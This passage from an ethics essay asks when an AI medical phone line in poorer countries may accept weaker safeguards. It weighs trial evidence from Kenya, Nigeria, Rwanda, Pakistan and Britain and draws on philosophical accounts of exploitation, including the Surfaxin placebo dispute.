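By this formula, great need could justify risks that few parents or doctors would accept. Where rotavirus kills 1 child in 200, a vaccine that prevents half of these deaths saves 1 child in 400. If saving slightly more children than it kills were enough, the vaccine could kill almost 1 child in 400, about 100 times as many as RotaShield would have killed on the assumptions above.

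A reviewer can set a limit by fixing *k* in advance. If a product must save 50 people for each one it kills, the same vaccine may kill no more than 1 child in 20,000. Choosing *k* is partly a matter of judgment, but a developer should use the same value everywhere. Under the argument from need, the permitted harm rises because *N* is larger, which is no reason to lower *k*. A company that demands a ratio of 50 at home and accepts 5 abroad applies different principles to different people.

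Bhan and Green add a necessity condition, which allows a risk only if no less harmful method would achieve the same end. This rules out the phone line if a safer version with nurses is feasible, however great the callers' need. The condition becomes stricter as safer methods become available. It helps least where no safer method exists, and the reviewer can then rely only on *k*.

Bærøe and colleagues would prefer shared rules that do not depend on context, at least until countries have institutions that can make these decisions well. They expect people to tolerate more risk from AI the worse their present situation is, and they fear that poorer countries will end up with a lower ethical standard. That danger is real, but a rule that ignores context can also do harm. In the rotavirus case, keeping the same age limits everywhere would, on the 2012 estimates, have let 47,200 more children die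 from rotavirus each year. A rule that every country must measure the risk and apply the same *k* would also be universal, and it would have allowed the late doses.

### Whether withholding AI is itself unethical

If people can die because a system is unavailable, refusing to release it also needs a justification. In *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?*, Vota (2025) argues that withholding generative AI from health systems in poorer countries will soon be "as morally indefensible as denying any other life-saving intervention". Vota, who works on technology for international development, cites a worldwide shortage of 2.8 million doctors and says that poorer countries will never train enough. In many places, he writes, the choice is between care with AI and no care at all.

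His conclusion is narrower than this suggests. He thinks using AI is a duty only where human expertise is scarce and the AI "demonstrably outperforms available alternatives". He also wants human oversight, local adaptation and a say for the communities concerned. The phone line would not have the oversight he wants, and the company has not yet shown that it outperforms any alternative.

Chris Zielinski raised two problems in a comment on the essay. Patients can seek redress when a human makes a mistake, but it is unclear what they can do when an AI does. And if a doctor must be present whenever anyone uses the AI, it saves no staff. Services such as PROMPTS partly solve the staffing problem by having nurses concentrate on the most worrying messages. The problem of redress remains unsolved wherever nobody has agreed to pay for injuries.

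In a later essay on ICTworks, a website he co-founded, Vota still holds that refusing to use AI has an ethical downside. But he now warns that "the urgency argument has been weaponized" and that people use it to expand tools that have not earned expansion. He describes sales presentations that rely on a projected shortage of 10 million health workers by 2030 and on 8.6 million deaths a year from inadequate access to good care.

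Those figures measure *N* but not *v*, the share of the deaths that a particular tool would prevent. Similarly, the 600,000 deaths a year from rotavirus made it urgent to test RotaShield in Africa and Asia, but they were not evidence of whether it would work there.

The essay recommends five questions from an article in *Lancet Primary Care*: whether a tool helps health workers at their hardest moments, covers patients whom records tend to miss, has evidence from real clinics, lets people review and correct its decisions, and protects staff from blame for its errors. The question about evidence is the most relevant to the argument from need. A model can score better on an accuracy test and still lengthen consultations and send more patients to hospital unnecessarily. In a clinic with one nurse, that would leave less time for other patients.

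## Checking that evidence of benefit applies where the system will be used

The company expects its phone line to get 15 of every 20 emergencies to hospital in time, compared with 12 without it, and it needs evidence for this. Developers often have some, but it may come from an older model, different users or a better-staffed place. PETRA's labour-only course would have looked effective next to an American control group, and results from staffed clinics could similarly overstate a phone line's benefit.

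For each study, a reviewer should check which version of the system the researchers tested, who used it, and who was in charge of the patient. Some of the best evidence from a poorer country concerns AI Consult, a tool for health workers in Kenya.

### The AI Consult studies in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients usually see a clinical officer with a three-year diploma, who diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor present. A tool called AI Consult sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's model GPT-4o and shows the officer its comments. The officer makes every decision, and patients never see the tool.

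Two different versions of the tool share the name. In the 2024 version, officers had to press a button to get advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on a panel of doctors who reviewed 1,469 records from that version. The doctors found potentially harmful advice in 115 records, though they rated 78 of these as minor concerns. In 67 of the 115, the officer's final notes followed that advice fully or in part. The tool also reduced a risk in the officer's first draft in 118 records, and follow-up found that the bad advice had harmed no patients.

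The officers stopped 48 of 115 harmful recommendations, or 42%. The imagined company's safety case assumed that its clinicians would stop 90%, which would let its model give a dangerous answer up to once in 50 drafts and still meet the threshold of 1 in 500. If they stopped only 42%, the model could give one no more than about once in 290 drafts.

The 2025 version checks the notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must open a red warning before they can continue. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to clinicians with and without this version, 39,849 in all. Independent doctors who rated the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The drop in treatment errors amounts to about one fewer visit with such an error for every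 14 visits. When staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group, a difference that could easily be chance.

All but one of the study's 18 authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. The benefit grew after Penda began actively encouraging its staff to use the tool, so a clinic that just installs the software may gain less.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), then ran a randomised trial of the same version. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned moves to emergency care, missed diagnoses and deaths. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool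 (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

Those raw rates slightly favour care without the tool, but the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.77, meaning the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in failures to a small increase. In absolute terms, the estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

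The trial therefore did not show whether the tool makes patients healthier. The researchers had planned it to detect a drop in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told reporters that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

### Why better decisions may not produce healthier patients

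In the same trial, six Kenyan family doctors rated 2,000 sets of notes without knowing which officers had the tool. They were clearly more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the tool. For several reasons, care can improve like this while outcomes barely change.

One is that most patients in primary care get better anyway, as Alastair Denniston, another co-author, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. One fewer treatment error in every 14 visits is about 72 fewer per 1,000. If one in 20 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure, an invented but plausible share, the tool prevents three to four failures per 1,000 patients. The smallest reduction the trial could reliably detect was about ten per 1,000.

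Officers also ignored much of the advice. The doctors rated 92% of the 1,000 red-warning responses they reviewed as safe and appropriate, but officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and not at all in 23%. Even good advice does not help patients if officers disregard it or if the patients cannot afford the medicine.

A third possibility is that a language model is better at improving notes, which the doctors judged, than at improving care. A study in Nigeria tested this directly.

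### Studies in Nigeria, Rwanda and Pakistan

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) ran their study at two clinics in Kano. A community health worker saw each patient, wrote a care plan, and could revise it after receiving comments from a language model. A physician then examined the same patient and provided all the treatment, and the health worker's plan was never carried out. The physician later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

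The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and reported in 95% of cases that the model had helped them provide better care. The physicians who had examined the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans, but the revisions lowered that figure by only about one percentage point, which could be chance. The model's comments also led to 27 extra tests for anaemia, of which only one was positive.

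Abaluck and colleagues also asked academic physicians to judge the plans of 59 patients from the written record alone. These reviewers found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the error rate was about 16 percentage points lower for the revised ones. Ratings by the physicians who had met the same patients showed no significant improvement. Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with high blood pressure. The academics may have known more about the long-term risks, or the physicians on site may have known that a particular patient would not benefit from more aggressive treatment. Either way, a developer with only the academics' ratings would have reported a clear success.

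The study also measured how well the health workers filtered the model's advice. Of the changes the model suggested, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of the changes the health workers accepted, so the workers chose only slightly better than chance.

In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 medical questions from community health workers in Rwanda and compared five language models' answers with those of local doctors and nurses. Expert raters scored a sample of the answers out of five. Every model scored higher than the clinicians, and the best, Gemini 2, averaged 0.83 points higher than local general practitioners. Scores fell by only 0.15 points when the questions were asked in Kinyarwanda, although one model, Meditron, produced nothing usable in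 that language. An answer from a model cost less than half a US cent, compared with $5.43 for one from a doctor.

This is good evidence that the models have more than enough medical knowledge to be useful. But no patient was involved, and the questions were unusually clear. The researchers had trained the health workers to describe a case in a set order, and nurses then removed about a fifth of the questions submitted (1,534 of 7,143), partly because some lacked the information needed for a sound answer. The company will have to respond to callers who leave out that information.

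The Pakistani study was a randomised trial with 58 licensed physicians. Those who used GPT-4o averaged 71% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those with conventional resources, according to LUMS in *LUMS Faculty Study on AI-Assisted Diagnosis Published in Nature Health*. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, which appears to describe the same trial, reports that the participants were first trained in how language models work and where they fail. Callers to a phone line would not have had this training.

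| Study | Who was in charge of the patient | Model | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues, Kenya | A clinical officer | GPT-4o | Errors in the notes |
| Agweyu and colleagues, Kenya (trial) | A clinical officer | GPT-4o | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Abaluck and colleagues, Nigeria | A physician, who gave all the treatment | Not named; in use by January 2025 | Quality of care plans, and test results |
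| Rutunda and colleagues, Rwanda | Nobody, since there were no patients | Gemini 2, GPT-4o and three others | Quality of written answers |
| LUMS, Pakistan | A physician made each diagnosis | GPT-4o | Diagnostic reasoning |

OpenAI first released GPT-4o in May 2024, so it was two and a half years old by December 2026, and the other models in the table were almost two years old or more. Newer models are much better at medical questions, so these studies probably understate the quality of the advice a company could offer now. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" that newer models are likely to improve on. A company that wants to rely on the studies can run its current model on the same cases to check that the advice has improved. This test will not show whether health workers follow the advice more often or whether patients recover.

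### What the clinician contributes

None of these studies supports releasing a system for patients to use without a clinician. Michigan Public describes a case that helps explain why. A mother brought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose to a Penda clinic. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. AI Consult flagged the raised heart rate in her notes and recommended that she check his heart. She heard a murmur through her stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

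AI Consult deserves credit for that diagnosis, but the diagnosis depended on Njeri at every step. She recorded the heart rate, had the stethoscope and the training to recognise the sound, and arranged the referral. If the boy's mother had phoned the company instead, she would probably have described a stuffy nose, and the model would not have had his heart rate.

A trial with a clinician therefore measures the clinician and the model together. If 1,000 patients do well under that arrangement, the result does not show how many would have done well with the model alone. The Kenyan trial also excluded patients who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral, who matter most to the phone line, so it provides no evidence that the tool gets emergency patients to hospital sooner. Agweyu and colleagues add that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harm, and that finding no difference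 in such harm does not show that the two kinds of care are equally safe.

The evidence applies better where the release resembles the trial. The Borgen Project reports that in January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced they would spend $50 million on AI tools for primary care workers in 1,000 clinics, starting in Rwanda. Those workers will still examine patients, as workers did at Penda. But Penda's clinics are urban and private, with regular audits and electronic records. A rural public clinic could benefit more because its care has more room to improve, or less because its staff have no time to read the warnings.

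### When human review makes a system less accurate

There is also evidence against requiring a clinician. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, ask questions, order tests and agree on a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that it correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist doctors with reference materials. On more ordinary emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Sizov (2026), a Ukrainian report on the study, notes that the best results came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which are much newer than the model in the African trials.

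If both rates for the hard cases held for the same 100 patients, a doctor who overruled the system whenever they disagreed would replace a right answer with a wrong one in at least 47 cases and correct the system's error in at most 17.

The doctors in the study were generalists working alone, whereas in practice specialists or whole teams would handle such difficult cases. This objection to the study matters in Boston, but it matters little in a district with no specialists, where even those generalists might be better than the care that callers can get.

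*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from an older trial, in which 50 American doctors solved written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions that the trial did not measure why doctors failed to benefit. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The Pakistani physicians, who had received training, gained much more, so the problem may be fixable.

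The simple formula for uncaught harm assumes that a reviewer only removes errors, but a reviewer can also introduce them. Suppose a model gives 10 dangerous answers in every 1,000. A reviewer catches nine of them but wrongly changes 12 of the 990 safe answers into dangerous ones. Patients then receive 13 dangerous answers instead of 10. As models improve, the reviewer has fewer errors to catch but no fewer opportunities to introduce new ones.

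A company could therefore have a good case for dropping the clinician's review if it showed that its model does better without that review for the people who will use the service. Simulated cases leave out much of what those people would bring to the service. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft is working with a Boston hospital on a study of real patients.

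In the simulation, the system could order a test and get the result, but a caller far from a hospital may have no access to a laboratory, and perhaps not even a thermometer. Someone had already examined the simulated patients and recorded the findings accurately, and every question got an answer. Real callers forget things, misjudge how ill they are, or hang up.

The journal's cases also all involve a serious illness that somebody eventually identified, whereas most callers do not have one. If 20 of every 1,000 callers have an emergency and the model wrongly sends 5% of the others to hospital, it causes 49 unnecessary journeys. A test of only seriously ill patients cannot detect these unnecessary journeys, which in a small hospital could delay treatment for the 20 who need it.

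### People who use chatbots on their own

The closest evidence to the phone line comes from studies of ordinary people using chatbots without professional help. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to user interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked.

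| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People given a chatbot did no better than the control group on either question. They often left out important details, and they did not always act on a correct suggestion. Bean and colleagues also found that tests with simulated patients did not predict these problems, which is another reason not to rely on simulations alone.

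The participants were not ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully than someone reading about it. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But an early version of ChatGPT Health, launched in 2026, still underestimated the urgency of about half of true emergencies. A company should watch real users before concluding that better medical knowledge has solved the problem.

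The most relevant evidence for the phone line is therefore discouraging. It does not prove that the service would fail, because the British control group could search the internet and many of the company's callers cannot. The comparison has to include what these callers would do on their own. The Nigerian fever test had a similar gap, since it did not measure how health workers do without a model.

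### Testing the release itself

The company could settle the question by running its own trial. It could open the line in some districts a few months before others, choosing the order at random, and compare what happens to people with emergencies in the two groups. The later districts would serve as a local comparison group, and no one would be permanently denied the service.

Such a trial would need fewer than 139,000 people, because the company claims a much larger benefit than the Kenyan trial was designed to detect: a rise from 60% to 75% in the share of emergencies reaching hospital in time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial needs about 150 emergencies in each group. At 20 emergencies per 1,000 people, it would have to follow about 7,500 people in each group, or 15,000 in all. The Kenyan trial enlarged its sample by half because patients of the same officer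 tend to have similar results. The same allowance would bring the company's trial to 22,500 people, and districts may differ enough to require more. A service as busy as PROMPTS could find enough users quickly.

Finding out what happened to them is the expensive part. The company would also have to find comparable people in the districts without the line, for example through local health workers, since nobody there would be calling. In the Kenyan trial, research assistants who did not work for Penda phoned patients 3 and 14 days after each visit and kept trying those who did not answer. They lost touch with only 90 of about 9,700 patients. The company would need to be nearly as thorough. With 150 emergencies in each group, it expects about 90 people to reach hospital in time without the line and 112 with it, a difference of 22. If it lost track of about 20 people with emergencies, some of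 whom may have died, the missing cases could account for almost all of that difference.

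## Telling a justified relaxation from exploitation

Suppose the phone line in the company's trial gets 15 of every 20 emergencies to hospital in time instead of 12, and the callers are glad to have it. The company may still be exploiting them. Exploiting people means taking unfair advantage of them, and most philosophers who write about exploitation think its victims can gain from a deal and freely agree to it.

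### What makes a deal unfair

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a lost hiker who runs out of water in a desert and meets someone selling it at $1,000 a bottle. Both sides gain from the sale, because the hiker would rather pay than die, but she ends up worse off than she would with a fair price.

A fair sale is hard to define. An equal split of the gains can't be the test, because if the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9% of the gains and would count as exploiting the seller. Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Exploitation* (1996) is the usual starting point, proposed that the fair price is the one a competitive market would set if nobody was misinformed or under undue pressure. With several sellers in the desert, water would cost a few dollars. John Locke held a similar view in 1661. He thought a merchant could charge more for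 corn in a port near famine than in an ordinary one, since that was the going price there, but could not sell a £100 anchor for £5,000 to the captain of a ship in distress.

Callers to the phone line may pay little, but they also accept more risk in exchange for the service. Suppose the service makes a profit of $100,000 a year, and nurses for the most worrying calls would cost $60,000. If several companies competed for well-informed callers, one of them would probably hire nurses to attract more callers, and the others would have to follow. By Wertheimer's test, a company that faces no competition and hires no nurses is taking an unfair share.

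The test is less helpful if the nurses would cost $140,000. No competitor would then offer them, so the deal would pass the test however dangerous the line is. Kuyumcuoğlu, in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, notes that the philosopher Ruth Sample considers Wertheimer's standard conservative. Sample thinks a deal is fair only if it respects the other person's basic needs. On her view, someone who sees another person's need only as a chance to profit exploits that person. Her standard protects poor people better, but it is hard to apply to a single transaction, since someone who buys an apple from a poor stallholder surely doesn't owe her a year's living.

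### The argument that an unfair deal is no worse than none

The company can reply that hundreds of other companies offer these callers nothing, and nobody accuses them of wrongdoing. This reply relies on what Wertheimer called the *non-worseness claim*, which holds that if it is permissible to make no deal, then a deal that benefits both sides and that both accept cannot be morally worse than no deal.

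1. The company may permissibly offer no service in the region.
2. The weaker service leaves the company and its callers better off than no service, the callers agree to it, and it harms nobody else.
3. Offering such a service cannot be morally worse than offering none. (This is the non-worseness claim.)
4. A wrong act is always morally worse than a permissible alternative.
5. So it is not wrong to offer the weaker service.

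The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. The non-worseness claim is attractive because people object to exploitation out of concern for its victims. *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation* (2016) points out that the same concern is a reason to reject any view on which doing nothing for them is better.

Matt Zwolinski has defended the claim in writing about sweatshops and about people who sell generators at inflated prices after a disaster. These sellers do more for the victims than people who stay at home. Wertheimer's own position is less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites him as a source of the claim but also lists him, for his 1996 book, among those who doubt it, as most theorists of exploitation do.

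In *Better to Exploit than to Neglect*, Erik Malmqvist, another doubter, describes how the puzzle arises in medical research. Sponsors have no duty to run trials in poorer countries, even where participants would benefit considerably. But sponsors that do run trials there must not exploit participants, even if the participants would benefit from the exploitation and agree to it.

### Which premise to give up

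Premise 2 may be false. Callers who believe that a nurse reads the answers have not agreed to the service they are getting. The line leaves people who live near a hospital worse off if it wrongly reassures them, and people who never call may also lose if the health ministry cancels a planned nurse line.

Brody rejects some critics' further objection that desperate people cannot freely agree to anything. Coercion normally means threatening to make people worse off unless they cooperate, and an offer that is too good to refuse contains no such threat. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* goes further, arguing that consent is valid in many standard examples of exploitation and that these examples may therefore not be wrong. A company that tells callers the truth and leaves no group worse off can probably defend premise 2.

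Joe Horton rejects premise 1, that the company may stay away. Muñoz's *Exploitation and Effective Altruism* presents his example, in which Bob needs $1,000 for an operation to save his sight. You offer him the money for 100 days of work in your sweatshop, at 16 hours a day, or about 63 cents an hour. His work is worth far more to you than $1,000, so you could ask for much less and still break even. Horton holds that it is wrong not to spare someone a serious harm when doing so would leave nobody worse off. He concludes that it is wrong to exploit Bob and also wrong to send him away.

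On this view, if nurses cost $60,000 and the phone line earns $100,000, the company must offer the line and staff it with nurses, because it could help the callers and still make a profit. This duty is unconditional, and it is demanding because it also applies to every other company that could run such a line without a loss.

Muñoz objects that an exploiter may be unable to offer better terms and still break even. In Hong Kong, many foreign domestic workers work 15 hours a day, six days a week, and must leave the country if they lose a job and cannot find another within two weeks. The arrangement looks exploitative, but it is far from obvious that the government could offer better terms without losing anything. Similarly, if nurses cost $140,000, Horton's principle does not require the company to provide them.

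Many people instead believe in a conditional duty: nobody has to make a deal, but anyone who makes one must make it fair. This belief conflicts with premise 3, so Benjamin Ferguson replaces that premise with the weaker claim that where mutually beneficial deals are possible, at least one of them is better than no deal, though the others need not be. Having no line can then be worse than having a line with nurses but better than having a line without them. This is hard to accept, because 15 emergencies arrive in time with a line without nurses and 12 with no line, and the callers would choose the line.

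Other critics of premise 3 look for a wrong that the callers' gain does not cancel. Nicholas Vrousalis identifies it as domination, by which he means using power over people to enrich oneself. Richard Arneson answers that a shopkeeper who sells a sandwich to a hungry customer also profits from a weakness, but does nothing wrong if the price is fair. Hillel Steiner argues that one side exploits the other if an earlier injustice causes it to gain more, and the other to gain less, than they would have without that injustice. His account fits Landes's argument that outside lenders helped to run down poor countries' health services. But Zwolinski imagines a builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down. The builder profits from an injustice but exploits nobody. Both counterexamples suggest that using someone's bad situation is exploitation only when the terms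 are also unfair.

Muñoz rejects premise 4, that a wrong act is always worse than a permissible one. Suppose that a building is about to collapse on two children. You can save one or both, but either way you will lose both your arms. You are permitted to save neither, because nobody has to give up their arms. It would be wrong to save only one, but surely not worse than saving none. Muñoz explains this by separating reasons from prerogatives. The loss of your arms gives you a prerogative to save neither child, but it doesn't excuse saving only one when you could save both with the same sacrifice.

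This reply seems the most useful for judging releases. A reviewer can accept that the weaker phone line is better than nothing and still say that the company is wrong to offer it. Whether outsiders should stop the company is a separate question. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* raises the possibility that outsiders should sometimes allow wrongdoing because it does more good than stopping it would. A reviewer could condemn the company for leaving out the nurses without wanting to shut down the line.

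### The Surfaxin proposal

A dispute over a medical trial tested these ideas a few years after the AZT trials. Premature babies with respiratory distress syndrome lack surfactant, a substance that makes the lungs easier to inflate, and many die without treatment. By 2001 American regulators had approved four replacement surfactants. Discovery Laboratories, an American company, wanted approval for a fifth, called Surfaxin.

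The company planned to test Surfaxin on 650 babies in Latin America (*The Surfaxin Trial and The Ethics of Exploitation in Global Clinical Research*). Half would get a placebo. According to Public Citizen's *Description of Efforts to Redesign Surfactant (Surfaxin) Study in Latin America* (2007), the company reasoned that people in those countries did not receive surfactant anyway. In a planned European trial of the drug, every baby would get either Surfaxin or an approved surfactant.

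Public Citizen's *Letter Requesting that HHS Halt Plans for Unethical Placebo-Controlled Study of Drug* went to the US health secretary in February 2001. It estimated that the placebo group would suffer 17 preventable deaths. At least 30% of premature babies in the four countries concerned died within 28 days, about half of those deaths were probably due to the syndrome, and surfactant reduced deaths by 34%, so

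325 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.34 ≈ 17.

The true figure could well have been higher. The 30% was the death rate for all premature babies, but every baby in the trial would have had the syndrome.

The same numbers give a rough forecast for all 650 babies, if Surfaxin works as well as the approved drugs.

| Plan | Deaths from the syndrome |
|---|---|
| No trial | 98 |
| Half the babies get a placebo | 81 |
| Every baby gets a surfactant | 64 |

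Someone who accepts the non-worseness claim will compare the first two rows and see a trial that saves 17 babies, whereas Public Citizen compared the last two and saw one that lets 17 die. Both are right about the numbers, so the dispute is about whether the company could have run the third trial.

The placebo group could apparently have been given surfactant. The babies in both groups would already have had breathing tubes, which is how doctors give it. A course cost between $1,079 and $2,440 at wholesale prices, so treating the whole placebo group would have cost roughly $350,000 to $790,000. The scientific case for a placebo was also weak. A review of six placebo trials had found clear benefits from synthetic surfactants and concluded that no more placebo trials of them were warranted. FDA staff did worry that inconsistent results in earlier trials would make it hard to interpret a finding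 that Surfaxin was no worse than an older drug, but the FDA's own documents described a placebo trial as "considered unethical in the USA".

In April, six weeks after the letter, the company dropped the placebo group, according to Public Citizen's *Placebo-Controlled Drug Trial in Latin America Redesigned* (2001). Huggett then reported plans for a trial comparing Surfaxin with existing surfactants in about 1,500 babies in North America, South America and Europe. The trade publication BioWorld reported that Surfaxin did better than an older synthetic surfactant in what seems to have been that trial, so the company did not need a placebo group to find out whether the drug worked.

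The redesign may still have left some babies worse off, because pressure for fairer terms helps people only if the other side doesn't withdraw. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Exploitation and Developing Countries* describes the original trial as cancelled. If any of the hospitals first chosen dropped out, their babies got no surfactant at all.

### Whom the knowledge was for

The sponsors of the AZT trials were looking for a treatment that poorer countries could afford and that richer ones did not need. Discovery Laboratories wanted approval in rich countries, where it would make most of its sales. Latin America accounted for 7% of international drug sales in 1999, compared with 40% for North America and 27% for Europe.

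London's *Equipoise and International Human-Subjects Research* distinguishes two kinds of exploitation. Researchers can exploit the mere fact that people are deprived, or they can exploit needy people for the benefit of better-off ones. Critics accused the AZT researchers of the first. The Surfaxin plan was open to both charges, and Public Citizen thought it might be the worse ethical offence even though it put fewer infants at risk.

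The contrast is imperfect, because the company's president told Public Citizen that if Surfaxin worked, the company would supply it at very low cost for ten years throughout the countries that hosted the trial. Babies there could have benefited greatly. Whether such a promise can make a trial fair is a separate dispute.

### Reasonable availability and fair benefits

In 1993 the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences said that, as a general rule, sponsors should make any successful product "reasonably available" to the community that hosted the research. The reasoning is that a community that bears the risks of a test should share in its benefits.

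Brody considers supplying a whole country with the treatment a worthy aim but a poor requirement, because the cost could prevent useful trials and the people most at risk of exploitation are the participants. He would instead guarantee participants the treatment, for instance in a woman's future pregnancies. But in the Surfaxin case, neither continued treatment nor cheap supplies would have helped a baby who died in the placebo group.

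The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and others proposed a rule of *fair benefits*. They argued that exploitation depends on how much a community benefits, not on what kind of benefit it gets. A village might prefer a well or a clinic to a drug for a disease that few people there have. The community should decide for itself whether the benefits are fair, and a public record of earlier agreements should help it bargain.

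London and Kevin Zollman object that this would work like an auction. Suppose a sponsor expects to gain $1 million from a trial, and any of five poor districts would accept $20,000 in benefits rather than lose it. If one district asks for $300,000, another can ask for $200,000, and the bidding may not stop until it nears $20,000. Each district agrees to the final terms and gains from them, so the process reproduces the bargain it was meant to prevent. A public record of past deals may even help sponsors find the lowest price.

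Side benefits are also easy to overvalue. Discovery Laboratories offered to train local doctors in newborn care. An article in Bioethics Today notes that essentially no data show that hosting trials improves local care.

For an AI release, reasonable availability would mean that people whose calls help to improve a model get the improved model. Fair benefits would let the company offer something else instead, such as tablets for the local school. Reasonable availability is the better rule where the missing benefit is safety, because tablets don't help a caller who receives dangerous advice, and districts competing for the service could give up their own protection to win it.

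### Five tests for a release

Benatar (2002), in *Reflections and recommendations on research ethics in developing countries*, argues that researchers should be able to justify any difference in how they treat people across contexts. A developer that relaxes a safety requirement should have to do the same. Five questions help to judge the developer's reasons.

1. Is the missing protection a real constraint or a saving?
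2. Did the developer leave out a safeguard that it could afford?
3. Who gains revenue, data or test results, and who bears the errors?
4. Did the developer choose the place because its rules are weak?
5. Is the developer working to end the gap in protection?

A constraint is an obstacle that the developer could not remove at a cost it accepts elsewhere. If no clinician in the region speaks the callers' language, the company cannot have one read every answer. If clinicians are available and the company prefers not to pay them, it is saving money by moving risk onto the callers. The difference matters because only a constraint would have led the company to treat its home customers the same way. Developers tend to describe savings as constraints, so a reviewer should ask what each missing protection would cost. For example, a company might cite a country's lack of usable courts as a constraint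 when it could agree to let callers claim compensation through an arbitrator.

A real constraint excuses the company only from the protections it rules out, so a reviewer must also look for substitutes. The company may be unable to have every answer read but still able to pay nurses for the most worrying calls. Horton's argument implies a reasonable minimum, which is that the company should provide any safeguard that would leave it no worse off than staying out of the region. The company can hardly call this too demanding, since it says it was free to stay out and would lose nothing compared with doing so. Insisting on such a safeguard is also likely to work, because the company still has a reason to come. Where competition has already removed the profit, the same demand may drive the service away.

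The question about gains and errors follows from Wertheimer's idea of an unfair share. Bioethics Today's *For a Few Benefits More* reports general agreement that research is exploitative when poorer communities bear most of the burdens and richer ones get most of the benefits, but no general agreement on what else justice requires. A company gains more than money from releasing an AI system. Suppose callers report 300 dangerous answers in a year, and the company uses the reports to correct the model it sells to clinics at home. The callers have served as unpaid testers. That may be fair if the phone line gets the corrected model at the same time, but it is plainly unfair if the line keeps the old one because it is cheaper to run.

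A reviewer should measure what a service enables people to do, not just how many people have access to it. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, Sahebi and Formosa (2025) use the capabilities approach, which judges a policy by what people are able to do and be, since the same resource does more for some people than for others. They point out that poorer countries supply much of the labour and minerals behind AI and may miss out on its benefits. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari use the same approach to ask when an AI system meaningfully benefits someone, and they treat exploitation and domination as ways a system can fail the people it is supposed to help. On this approach, answering a million calls does not in itself benefit the callers, even if it benefits the company.

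The fourth question concerns *ethics dumping*, a term with more than one sense. In research ethics, it means moving a dubious practice from a country with strict oversight to one with weaker oversight. The company would do this if it launched in a district because no regulator there could stop it. *Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence*, by Bélisle-Pipon and Victor, extends the term to developers, institutions and regulators that push ethical responsibility onto users who are not equipped to carry it. The company would do this if it told callers to check every answer with a doctor, knowing that they have none, and it could do so in a rich country too. Asking about affordable safeguards catches this second practice better, so the test here uses the older, narrower sense.

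Launching a product somewhere because the rules are weak is wrong partly because it affects other places. If developers go wherever they face the fewest duties, governments that want their services have a reason to keep protections low. Choosing weak rules also suggests that the developer expects its product to fail a stricter review. But a launch under weak rules does not prove that the developer sought them out. Eke (2024), in *Ethics and Governance of Neurotechnology in Africa*, describes devices that read or stimulate the brain arriving in African countries that regulate them little. Companies sell such devices in many places, so they may have entered Africa only to find more customers. Liao and colleagues, whom Bélisle-Pipon and Victor cite, accept that even ethics dumping in research is sometimes unintentional.

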